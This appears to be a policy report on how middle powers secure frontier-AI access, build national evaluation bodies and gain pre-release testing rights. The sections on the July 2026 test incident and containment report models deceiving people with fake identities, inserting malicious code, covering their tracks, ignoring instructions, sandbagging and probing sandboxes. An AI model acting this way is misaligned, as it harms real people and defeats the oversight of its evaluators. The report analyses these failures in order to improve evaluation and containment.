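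A contract can look fair and still leave the host state with little control. In Iran, the Anglo-Persian Oil Company calculated the government's royalties with complicated formulas, which helped keep the question of who controlled the oil out of negotiations. New contracts in the 1970s gave producing countries more formal authority, but many of those countries could not inspect the companies' operations well enough to use it. A state that accepts "priority access" to a data centre has a similar problem if only the operator can see who is using the machines.

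The lesson about skills is probably more useful. After producing countries nationalised their oil, they still relied on foreign experts, because local staff had mostly learned to operate particular suppliers' machinery while engineering and research stayed abroad. Yew and colleagues therefore suggest measuring how much technology a deal transfers, and distinguishing training on one vendor's products from skills that apply to any vendor's. The distinction matters for Nvidia's tools for building national models, because using them in production requires a licence that starts at $4,500 per GPU per year. At list price, 35,000 GPUs would cost about $158 million a year to license.

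Yew and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy with oil is imperfect. Oil companies came to buy something under the host's soil, whereas AI companies present themselves as suppliers. A data centre can also go wherever there is power, so a host that raises its price is easier to replace than a country with oil. The comparison is therefore a better guide to how a host can stay dependent than to how it might end that dependence. Oil producers could eventually nationalise because the oil kept its value without the companies, but only the land and power supply of a hosted data centre would keep their value in this way.

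### Is compute-for-access a good deal?

The strongest argument for hosting data centres is that developers urgently want sites and power, and the deal can benefit both sides. Leicht considers trading compute for access the best general option proposed so far for securing access to frontier models. A developer with a lot of capacity in one country would also lose more by cutting that country off, and would have its own reasons to oppose an American order to do so.

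Leicht's *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers*, by contrast, advises a middle power to get only enough computing power for its most important domestic uses and to seek influence elsewhere, in industries such as robotics, chipmaking equipment or advanced manufacturing that turn cheap AI into economic or military strength. Germany, for example, is ahead of the Gulf in manufacturing but behind it in energy, and neither could easily catch up. The two recommendations are compatible if states with energy to spare host data centres and everyone else follows the narrower plan.

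Leicht also urges states to negotiate early, because terms will worsen as AI becomes more important. Another reason to negotiate early is that the obsolescing bargain is weak, so a state that expects to improve its contract after construction may find that it no longer has the leverage to do so. Cutting off a developer's electricity would probably work only once, because other investors would notice.

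A data-centre campus can need a large share of the power supply even in a country rich in energy. At full capacity, the Abu Dhabi campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*). Water is also a constraint in dry countries. Microsoft's $329 million plan for South Africa includes spending on power and water readiness as well as land. A government can recover some of the cost of supplying power and water through tariffs, but only if it sets them before the developer picks a site.

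A contract with a developer cannot bind the US government, so even a well-written guarantee gives a host limited protection. If a host had obtained Leicht's guarantee of parity with the US commercial market before June 2026, Anthropic's shutdown that month would not have breached it, because American customers lost the models too. Once some US institutions had Mythos 5 back, the host could have complained of unequal treatment, but Anthropic could not legally have given the host access.

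Unlike most hosts, the UAE made an agreement directly with the US government. Most of the agreement's published obligations fall on the UAE, and the chip approvals depend on continuing US checks. The June order did not properly test this relationship, because it concerned Anthropic's models and the campus had not opened.

A host can protect itself better by asking for part of the hardware as well as access. Suppose it reserves a tenth of the site for its own use, with the right to run open-weight models there if it loses the frontier model. The reserved machines no longer earn anything for the developer, so the deal is worth 136 instead of 140 and the state gets 73 instead of 75. If the reserve provides a substitute worth 60, the state is left with 60 rather than 20 when access is revoked. The state's expected value is then 73 − 13*q* with the reserve and 75 − 55*q* without it, where *q*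 is the probability of revocation. The reserve makes the state better off on average if *q* is above about one in twenty.

A tenth of a 200 MW site, or 20 MW, would power about 6,400 GPUs at HUMAIN's planned power per GPU, which is more than Isambard-AI has. To take over these machines, the state would need its own administrators and a tested substitute model, and the chips' export licence would have to allow the change of user. Under the published terms of the UAE campus, a ministry could do so only if Washington approved it as a cloud provider.

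## What it takes to build a national evaluation body

A state that keeps accelerators in reserve for a substitute model still has to find out whether the substitute is good enough. A national evaluation body can test this, as well as whether a foreign model is safe to use in a hospital and whether it is capable of attacking one. The findings help in a negotiation only if the other side believes them, which depends largely on how the body runs its tests.

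### One evaluation from start to finish

A health ministry might ask whether criminals could use a new model to break into hospital networks. Evaluators can't test a question that broad, so they narrow it to whether a model that already has access to a small, undefended network can take over the rest without human help. The British and American test of Kimi K3 measured roughly this on a simulated 32-step network, though hospital networks are supposed to be defended.

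The evaluators then build the task. In a cyber test, this is often a simulated network (a cyber range) containing a "flag", a protected piece of data that the model has to retrieve. They also have to check that the intended route to the flag works. The British AI Security Institute's (AISI's) *Incident Report*, on a test that went wrong in July 2026, describes runs in which a faulty prompt led the model to treat the task as impossible to solve without exceeding its scope.

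A model only produces text, so the evaluators connect it to software that runs its commands and returns the results. They decide which hacking tools it gets, how much computing power it may use and whether to switch off the developer's filters. Testing without the filters shows what an attacker who bypassed them could do.

One run is not enough, because the same model can succeed once and fail the next time. If *p* is the true success rate and *n* the number of runs, the measured rate has a standard error of

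√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

so halving the uncertainty takes four times as many runs. The table gives exact 95 percent intervals, since this formula is unreliable for small numbers of runs.

| Successful runs | True success rates compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0 to 31% |
| 1 of 10 | 0.3 to 45% |
| 3 of 10 | 7 to 65% |
| 0 of 100 | 0 to 4% |
| 10 of 100 | 5 to 18% |

Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step simulated attack in three of ten attempts in April 2026, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Kimi K3 later completed it in one of ten. These results alone don't show which model is better. Counting the steps completed in each run gives more information from the same ten attempts.

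Evaluators can often afford more runs. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a March 2026 figure from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) of about £65 for a full attempt at a simulated company network, so a hundred attempts would cost about £6,500. AISI has released optstop, software that keeps testing where the uncertainty is high and stops where the estimate is already precise.

A human baseline makes a model's score easier to interpret. A minister learns more from hearing that the 32-step attack would take an expert about 20 hours than from hearing how many steps a model completed.

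Grading is easy when a model either finds the flag or doesn't. Evaluators often use another model to grade written answers, and then have to check its grades against those of human experts. They also have to read records of the runs, because a model can find a flag without demonstrating the skill being tested, for instance by looking up a published solution. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

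The final report should give the number of runs, the uncertainty and the test conditions, including any safeguards the evaluators switched off. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that Kimi K3's overall cyber score had a wide confidence interval because it rested on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. A developer that dislikes a result will look for such weaknesses, so it is better for the evaluators to report them first.

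### Why weak testing understates ability

*Elicitation* means getting a model to perform as well as it can. A model that completes a task can do at least that much, so *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes demonstrated abilities as a lower bound. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the evaluators may have given it a poor prompt, the wrong tools or too little time.

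Small faults in the set-up matter most on long tasks. Suppose an attack has 32 independent steps and the model gets one try at each. With a 90 percent chance of success at each step, it completes the attack 3 percent of the time. If better tools raise that chance to 97 percent, it completes the attack 38 percent of the time. Real models can retry and real steps depend on one another, so these figures only illustrate how modestly better tools can make an apparently harmless model dangerous.

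Computing budgets have a similar effect. AISI found that raising the usual limits on how much computing an AI agent may use changes its measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve, and how fast frontier AI appears to improve. An evaluation body that saves money by stopping runs early may therefore falsely reassure its government.

A model may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave better because it recognises a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that AISI's researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of part of an October 2026 study because it suspected a simulation too often for them to trust the results. Behaving better under test can make a model look safer than it is, even when evaluators choose its tools well.

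Weak elicitation can also cost a state money in a negotiation. Suppose a ministry has spent a year adjusting its prompts to a closed model and tries an open-weight substitute for one afternoon. The substitute will look worse than it is, and officials may accept terms they could have refused. A fair comparison needs similar effort on both models.

### Inspect and the work it saves

AISI released its test software, Inspect, as open source in April 2024. An evaluation in Inspect combines a set of tasks, a procedure for the model to attempt them and a scoring method. Testers can swap in a different model without rewriting the rest. Inspect also supports multi-turn conversations, tool use and grading by other models.

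AISI has since published dozens of ready-made evaluations, a toolkit for isolating agents during tests, and Inspect Scout, a program for analysing records of agents' runs. In June 2026 it began releasing other parts of its research software. According to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the United States.

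A new evaluation body can therefore start without writing its own framework, and another institute can rerun its tests more easily. Building the tasks takes more work. AISI wrote in November 2024 that its test suites had taken thousands of hours to build (5,000 hours would be about three years of work for one person). A body that wants to measure dangerous abilities also needs some private tasks that developers cannot train on.

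Cavanaugh and Camilleri think Inspect could become the industry standard. That would give Britain influence over how others test models, but little to bargain with. Anyone can already download Inspect, so Britain could not withhold it from a country or company that refused a request.

### Staff, computing and secrets

Britain hired quickly. In June 2023 its science department had one AI researcher, and by May 2024 AISI had more than 30 technical researchers. It recruited leaders from Google DeepMind and Oxford, both nearby. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that it has kept attracting strong technical staff even though it pays less than the private sector. A government in a country with no large AI laboratory would have fewer people to recruit, and might have to exempt the body from civil-service pay scales.

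How much computing a national evaluation body needs depends on whether the models it tests are closed or open-weight. Evaluators can test a closed model through the developer's interface, using the developer's accelerators. To test an open-weight model, they need their own accelerators, which a regional compute provider could supply. Testing on domestic machines also keeps private test tasks from the developer, which could in principle read anything evaluators send to its servers.

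State evaluators have an advantage where the important facts are secret. In October 2024, AISI argued that state-backed evaluators have unique expertise for building national-security information into their tests. For example, an intelligence agency may know which step most often defeats people who try to make a biological weapon. A test of that step measures the danger better than a general biology exam, but publishing it could help people trying to make such a weapon. The evaluation body would therefore need secure rooms, computers with no outside connection, and staff with security clearance.

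Few smaller states have this expertise in both hacking and biology. Many have a cybersecurity agency that could lend staff and premises, as the NCSC has supported AISI. Covering one field properly is probably cheaper than hiring a single specialist in each.

### How the main bodies compare

The resources in this table date from the bodies' early years, so they show scale better than current spending.

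| Body | Where it sits | Early resources | Power to make a developer submit to testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, Britain | Science and technology department | £100 million from 2023 | None |
| CAISI, United States | Standards agency of the Commerce Department | Up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024 | None of its own; works through voluntary agreements |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | More than 140 staff planned in 2024 | The AI Act lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose models |
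| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Industry department | C$50 million over five years from 2024 | None |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Digital Trust Centre at a university | S$50 million for the centre from 2022 | None |

The headline figures are hard to compare. The AI Office's planned staff were also to work on regulation, research and innovation policy, so far fewer would test models. Singapore's centre was already working on other digital technologies when the government made it the national institute in 2024. Canada's budget works out to C$10 million a year, less than the tens of millions of dollars that Woodward and Rogoyski allow for testing models and training staff.

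Greater capacity does not give an evaluation body more authority over developers. TNW reports that Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. Yet AISI depends on developers' goodwill to see a model before its release. AISI also states in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it is not trying to impose requirements on developers. That post names as a partner the "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence", which appears to be CAISI under a new name.

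It is hard to keep an evaluation body independent of industry promotion because governments tend to put AI testing and AI industrial policy in the same department. The clearest case is the United States, where the Commerce Department renamed its AI testing institute CAISI in June 2025 and also told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. A foreign government can still learn from CAISI's tests, but it has reason to check any result that helps American companies sell their models.

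Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to help build Britain's AI assurance industry, the firms that test and certify AI systems for others. AISI would help set requirements for firms that want government work, and the national accreditation service would certify those firms. Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that ministers would have to widen AISI's remit. Leaving certification to a separate body is sensible, but AISI would still promote an industry whose work it might later have to criticise.

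### The July 2026 incident

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AI agents in one of AISI's cyber tests acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one, using 122 runs across seven models. The agents had internet access so they could download tools, and AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block misuse.

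Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers and created several fake identities to press one of them to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent people messages and files meant to make them, or their AI coding assistants, run harmful code. The maintainer rejected the change, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

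Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

One agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with others working on the same challenge. Later agents found and reused its accounts and files. This was a security failure, and it damaged the experiment because the runs were not independent, which confidence intervals like those above assume.

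AISI's security team noticed the problem on the morning of 28 July because data was leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. The alert came from general security monitoring, and nobody had built a system to watch the agents' actions as they happened.

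### Why instructions are not enough

Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as "personas" in the exercise. To find out whether better information would have stopped it, Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the test with a simulator in place of the internet. They started from a summary of the agent's earlier work, like those models rely on during long tasks, and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test.

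With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually agreed, when asked directly, that an attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But it still attacked in every replay, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers added a section that told it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 replays. They note that an operator would normally put such an instruction in the prompt, where a model might give it more weight.

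Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm, so the problem is not limited to Mythos 5. Opus 5.5, a later Anthropic model, did better, though perhaps partly because it more often suspected that the researchers were testing it.

Reading a model's reasoning is also an incomplete safeguard. Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for believing its targets were simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI from a file of instructions for AI assistants, although human programmers keep such files too. A monitor that accepts this reasoning will let the attack continue.

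Woodward and Rogoyski object to descriptions of AI models "going rogue". They blame a separate OpenAI incident in July on the people who disabled the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. AISI accepts that its own choices partly enabled what happened in its test, but the replays suggest that the model's behaviour was also at fault. An evaluation body cannot retrain a foreign company's model, so in practice it has to rely on controlling its own test environment. AISI (2026) likewise writes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected.

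### What containment requires

AISI committed to tighter limits on internet access, monitoring that can flag or block an action during a test, and test designs that assume a capable model may exceed its instructions. It paused its riskiest cyber tests while it made these changes. By 1 October it could resume most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The changes took about two months, with help from several teams and the NCSC. A body with 30 staff and without help from a similar agency might have lost much more time.

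Containment makes it harder to elicit an agent's full ability. For example, an agent with no internet access cannot download a tool that a real attacker would use, so the test may understate what it can do. Evaluators can reduce this problem by putting approved tools on a local server and simulating the websites the agent might need. Building a convincing simulation takes skilled work, and the agent may still detect that it is fake.

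Agents can also learn about their evaluators from inside a sandbox, the isolated environment in which they run. In April 2026 AISI reported that an open-source agent in one of its sandboxes had worked out the institute's name, a timeline of some of its research and the identity of a human operator. A body that handles classified tasks has to keep agents from finding such information as well as from reaching the internet.

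Private evaluators have had similar failures. In four earlier incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during tests built by one of Anthropic's evaluation partners. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records, missed one of the four incidents, and the company then searched 481 million records. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that two of the affected organisations had not noticed anything until Anthropic contacted them.

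So a government does not avoid the risk by hiring a private firm. The risk is also partly diplomatic, because if a state's own test damages an American company, the developer and the US government both have a reason to refuse that state's next request for a powerful model. Woodward and Rogoyski make the more encouraging point that any organisation can practise containment on its own machines without owning a frontier model.

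### What a small body should do itself

AISI had just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024, when it published its first results on models' abilities in hacking, chemistry, biology and autonomous work, and on how well the models' safeguards held up. A body with tens of staff can therefore do serious testing. But models can now carry out much longer tasks, so each test is harder to build and contain. A new body of that size would probably have to cover fewer subjects.

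Independent evaluators can do much of the general work. They have experienced staff, use the same software and sometimes test models with the safeguards off. AISI asked one of them, METR, to review the July incident. But independent evaluators are less able to use classified information, and those that depend on developers for income have a reason to please them. A state body can also test a model on government records that it cannot legally give to a private firm, and take an urgent finding directly to a minister or a hospital's security team.

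A national body could reasonably leave general benchmarks to others, since several organisations already publish them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri advise AISI against funding research or leading the use of AI in public services. AISI has already moved some way towards funding research through its Alignment Project, a coalition that pays for work on making AI systems behave as intended. The coalition had raised £27 million by February 2026 and chosen 60 projects. A body with a tenth of AISI's money would have a stronger reason to refuse such work, because assigning researchers to manage grants would leave fewer to run tests.

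A small body should also leave the most dangerous cyber tests to others until it can contain them. It could start with a test closer to its government's needs, such as having a closed model and an open-weight substitute summarize the same few hundred patient records, with doctors grading the summaries without knowing which model wrote them. The models would need no hacking tools or internet access. If the doctors found little difference, the health ministry would know before its next contract negotiation that it could use the open-weight model instead.

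## How evaluation bodies get access to unreleased models

A national evaluation body can test a released model by opening a customer account. To test an unreleased model, or one available only to selected organisations, it needs access from the developer. Developers often grant this voluntarily because they expect to benefit from the tests. The European Union can also demand access by law, but it could not enforce such demands until August 2026. Britain's AISI has no such power. It tested major models early by agreement until September 2026, when it missed one from Anthropic.

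News reports use "access" to mean several things. A water company with access to an unreleased model may be able to use it only to search its own software for flaws. Evaluators need time with the model before launch, and often a version with the safeguards switched off. An agency can be on a developer's list of users without getting early testing time or a version without safeguards.

### Why a developer might agree

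A developer has reason to open a model to an outside body if

*b* + *pF* > *c* + *h*

where *b* is what the developer gains from the tests, *c* is their cost in staff time, delay and risk of leaks, *F* is the penalty for refusing, *p* is the chance that a regulator would impose it, and *h* is the harm the developer expects from its home government if it agrees. If the evaluation body has no legal powers, *pF* is zero and *b* has to be large enough by itself.

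Suppose *b* is 10 and *c* is 4. The developer cooperates as long as its home government doesn't object. If that government asks it to refuse, and the developer would lose 20 by ignoring the request, it refuses. A foreign law with a penalty of 100 would change its decision only if *p* were above 14 percent. So a legal power helps only if the developer believes that the regulator will use it.

The size of *b* depends partly on who does the testing. By April 2026 AISI had more than 100 technical staff and had tested at least 16 models, including three frontier models that had not yet launched, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. On those figures, testing before release was the exception even in Britain. The developer gets skilled testers, some of whom can draw on state secrets, and a verdict that outsiders will believe more readily than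 its own. AISI's results made it harder for sceptics to call it advertising when Anthropic announced that Mythos was too dangerous for general release.

Developers also compete for goodwill. On 11 May, while the EU was still trying to get access to Mythos, Politico reported that OpenAI had offered the European Commission a rival model that could find and exploit software flaws. According to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, George Osborne, the former British finance minister who led the talks for OpenAI, said the aim was to help Europe defend its institutions and utilities. Anthropic made the EU its own offer about three weeks later. OpenAI's offer may have led Anthropic to act sooner, but no public evidence shows this.

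Some cooperation is more formal, such as the AI Security Institute's (AISI) research memorandum with Google DeepMind. Such memoranda usually record intentions, and an evaluation body can seldom enforce them. TNW reports that Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argues that an institute which relies on companies volunteering their models "has no teeth". Relying on companies for access could also tempt evaluators to soften their findings. AISI doesn't seem to have done so, since it published an account of Mythos 5 attacking a real software project during an AISI test.

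### What the EU can demand

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 its AI Office has had four main powers, which Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, lists by article:

- Article 91 lets it demand documents and information.
- Article 92 lets it evaluate a model and demand access for that purpose.
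- Article 93 lets it order a developer to correct a problem, and in serious cases take a model off the market.
- Article 101 lets it impose fines.

The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The percentage therefore sets the maximum for any developer with turnover above €500 million.

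The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August, sets the rules for an evaluation. The Commission first adopts a decision that sets a deadline and describes the access it wants. It can ask for access to the ordinary interface, the source code, the weights or the servers that host the model, and for at least as much access as the developer's own employees have. It can also specify how fast the model must respond, so that a developer can't meet the request with a connection too slow for serious testing.

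The Commission can require the developer to switch off logging that would record the tests, which keeps the test questions private. When the model runs on the developer's servers, AISI can keep its questions private only if the developer cooperates.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation, but it must first consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with a developer, and whether they had a contract with one in at least the previous 12 months. A strict reading could rule out some of the most experienced private testers, because developers are their main customers. The Commission can instead choose members of its AI Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. A majority of the panel can also issue an alert about a model, which allows the Commission to start asking questions or testing, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific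 Panel of Independent Experts*.

If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can act before it opens proceedings for a fine. It can keep a model off the market on a prima facie finding of a breach. Before imposing a fine, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

On paper, the EU can get much deeper access than AISI has, but it is unclear whether it can get that access before a model is released. The Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and lawyers question whether the Commission can investigate such tests at all. Stan's article on the new powers nevertheless describes them as covering evaluation before release. If the lawyers' doubts are correct, the Commission might be able to block a launch based on documents without having had a clear right to test the model first.

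It is also unclear when the Act applies to restricted models. Laura Caroli, who helped draft it, explained in April that the EU had no active role because Anthropic had not put Mythos on the market. But EU guidelines treat even internal use of a model as a market release if that use is essential to a product or service in the EU, or affects the rights of people there. Supplying a restricted model to a few European organisations might also count, which could give a cautious developer a reason to exclude Europeans from early access.

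The AI Office is also short of testers. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

### How the Commission has used its powers so far

The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the requests were titled "Simple request for information", and developers of models that may pose systemic risks got extra questions about their additional duties. Those duties cover dangers such as hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

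The Commission didn't name the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission had not sent the requests to every developer because it was already in close dialogue with some of them (Nemko Digital, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*, 2026).

The EU's tone hardened after AI agents broke into outside organisations during tests. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company's blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers it new for the Commission to raise a recall publicly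 in connection with actual incidents.

In October Virkkunen confirmed that the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received such requests after the AI Office judged the documents they had supplied voluntarily insufficient. Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, relays that report without verifying it. It is unclear whether the requests to the two companies went out on 24 August or later.

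The Commission has therefore used its power to demand information. There is no public evidence that it has formally ordered access to a model, restricted one or fined a developer. Four months is a short time, and the Act is designed for the Commission to gather information first. It can evaluate a model if the documents it has gathered aren't enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. The requests may lead to an evaluation.

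Developers may still doubt that it will go much further. According to Schwab and colleagues, Leicht considers enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile. *p* is lower because the Commission has agreed to cut back parts of the Act to help European competitiveness, and because the US government increasingly treats European technology rules as a trade dispute.

### Who got Mythos, and when

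Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and supplied it to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing. Anthropic named 12 of them, all American technology companies. AISI also tested the model and published its results within about a week. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish AISI's 32-step simulated attack.

European authorities had almost no access to the model. Politico asked officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies, and only Germany's confirmed that it had opened talks with Anthropic. Those talks had taught the agency something about how the model worked but hadn't led to direct access. The AI Office was also in talks with Anthropic but hadn't gained direct access by early May. That month, Anthropic turned down an invitation from the European Parliament, citing short notice, and 30 members from six political groups wrote to Virkkunen to demand access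 for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. No public record shows Anthropic formally refusing the EU, but the delay prevented testing as a refusal would have.

Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, did not think this was an emergency. He told the Parliament that companies were already finding and fixing their own flaws with less sophisticated models.

The first offer came after a meeting in San Francisco on 29 May. On 1 June Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported, citing unnamed people, that ENISA would join Project Glasswing. The next day Anthropic announced it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

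Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains how the company chose the organizations it added. Each had software that many others depended on, and for most of them Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. They included power, water, health and communications companies, and all had to meet security requirements before getting the model. Anthropic expanded the project after working for several weeks with existing partners, the security industry and the US government. It listed safety testers among its priorities for later rounds, so evaluation was not the main purpose of this one.

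Japan's government and some of its banks were among the new members. Its digital minister, Hisashi Matsumoto, welcomed the wider access for "like-minded nations", according to Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic’s Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026). OpenAI had also signalled it would supply Japan with a comparable model.

ENISA's invitation took much longer to turn into access. The EU first had to agree terms with Anthropic and set up a secure way to use the model, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. Then the US order of 12 June stopped Anthropic from supplying Mythos 5 to any foreigner. On 1 July, just after the order ended, the Commission said the invitation "has not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). ENISA was testing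 Mythos 5 by 10 September, 101 days after the first report of the offer. AISI was already testing the same model in July.

OpenAI gave ENISA access faster than Anthropic did. ENISA had GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Anthropic, because Astra was already public, while Anthropic had never made Mythos 5 generally available.

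| Model and release date in 2026 | Britain's AISI | The EU's ENISA |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Tested it and published results in April | No access; offer reported on 1 June |
| Mythos 5, 9 June | Testing it by 25 July | Testing it by 10 September |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | Tested it before release | Testing it about a week after release |
| Mythos 5.1, 1 September | No access before release | No access on 10 September |

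ENISA's tests are probably not an example of the AI Act at work, although The Next Web presents them as one of the first. The Act gives the Commission, not ENISA, the power to demand access to a model, and Regnier, in an email quoted by Techzine, attributed ENISA's access to "constructive collaboration with Anthropic". Neither side has said which configuration ENISA received, so outsiders don't know whether the safeguards were on and can't compare its results with AISI's.

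### Britain loses early access and gets it back

Anthropic's announcement, the best evidence for the start of the British dispute, described Mythos 5.1 as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and said the company was coordinating with the US government to add partners at home and abroad. The Financial Times reported that AISI had not received the model before its release, and that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute at that stage. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute had no access.

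On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Politico relied on two unnamed sources, one of them a senior administration official. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The companies declined to comment, and nobody has published the request.

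Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI. The other reports name only Mythos 5.1, so both instances may involve the same model.

The evidence for the reversal is thinner. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had again allowed AISI to test unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, after behind-the-scenes lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) repeats this account. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) says Reuters asked Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic about it and got no immediate response.

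American officials said the hold was meant to make sure that US systems were secure before the developers shared new models with partners. If a model can find flaws in widely used software, it makes sense to fix the most important systems before more people get it. But this argument supports only a short delay, and it applies to any early user, yet Anthropic gave comparable American organisations the model while AISI waited.

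The senior official also told Politico that the US should go first because "they're American companies", and called this the policy for every new frontier model. President Trump had been more aggressive, saying that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant. This is an objection to foreign oversight, so a quick American safety review would not resolve it.

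The dates don't fully fit the claim of a consistent policy. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without AISI's involvement, but AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it on 3 September. Perhaps US agencies had already finished with Astra, or treated Mythos more strictly because it has fewer safeguards. The White House may also have made its request only after Astra had reached AISI, which would leave Anthropic's earlier decision partly unexplained.

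Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute argued that a British strategy relying on AISI for more than the next two years "is unserious". In his view, Washington increasingly treats its AI lead as a security asset and may see a network of foreign institutes as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. The reported reversal makes this look too pessimistic about AISI's immediate future, but it also supports his underlying point, since AISI regained its access when Washington changed its mind.

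Narayan's lobbying may have worked, but a completed US review would have removed the official reason for the hold anyway. The administration was also becoming more open to some oversight, and its new AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models. If the Telegraph is right about the lobbying, Britain got further by appealing directly to Washington than it could have by relying on either company's goodwill.

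### What explains the pattern?

Six explanations are plausible, and each has a case that it doesn't fit.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical skill | AISI tested Mythos Preview months before any EU body had a Mythos model | AISI was no less skilled when it missed Mythos 5.1 |
| Alliance with the United States | Japan's government got Mythos in June | Britain lost early access, and Germany's agency had none in April |
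| Regulation | ENISA got Mythos 5 less than six weeks after the EU's powers took effect | Anthropic made the offer two months before that, and Britain has no such law |
| Market size | OpenAI approached Brussels unprompted, as far as is known | The EU is a bigger market than Britain or Japan but waited longer |
| Security needs | Anthropic chose partners whose failure could harm huge numbers of people | European infrastructure had the same needs in April |
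| US approval | The June order and the September request both came before foreign bodies gained or regained access | No public order or request explains why AISI was ahead of the EU in April |

Technical skill seems to best explain Britain's early start. The Decoder notes that Anthropic had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, so it was not simply avoiding European regulators. Europe lacked a counterpart that could work at the same technical level. Slow hiring and rigid pay scales had made it hard for the AI Office to build one.

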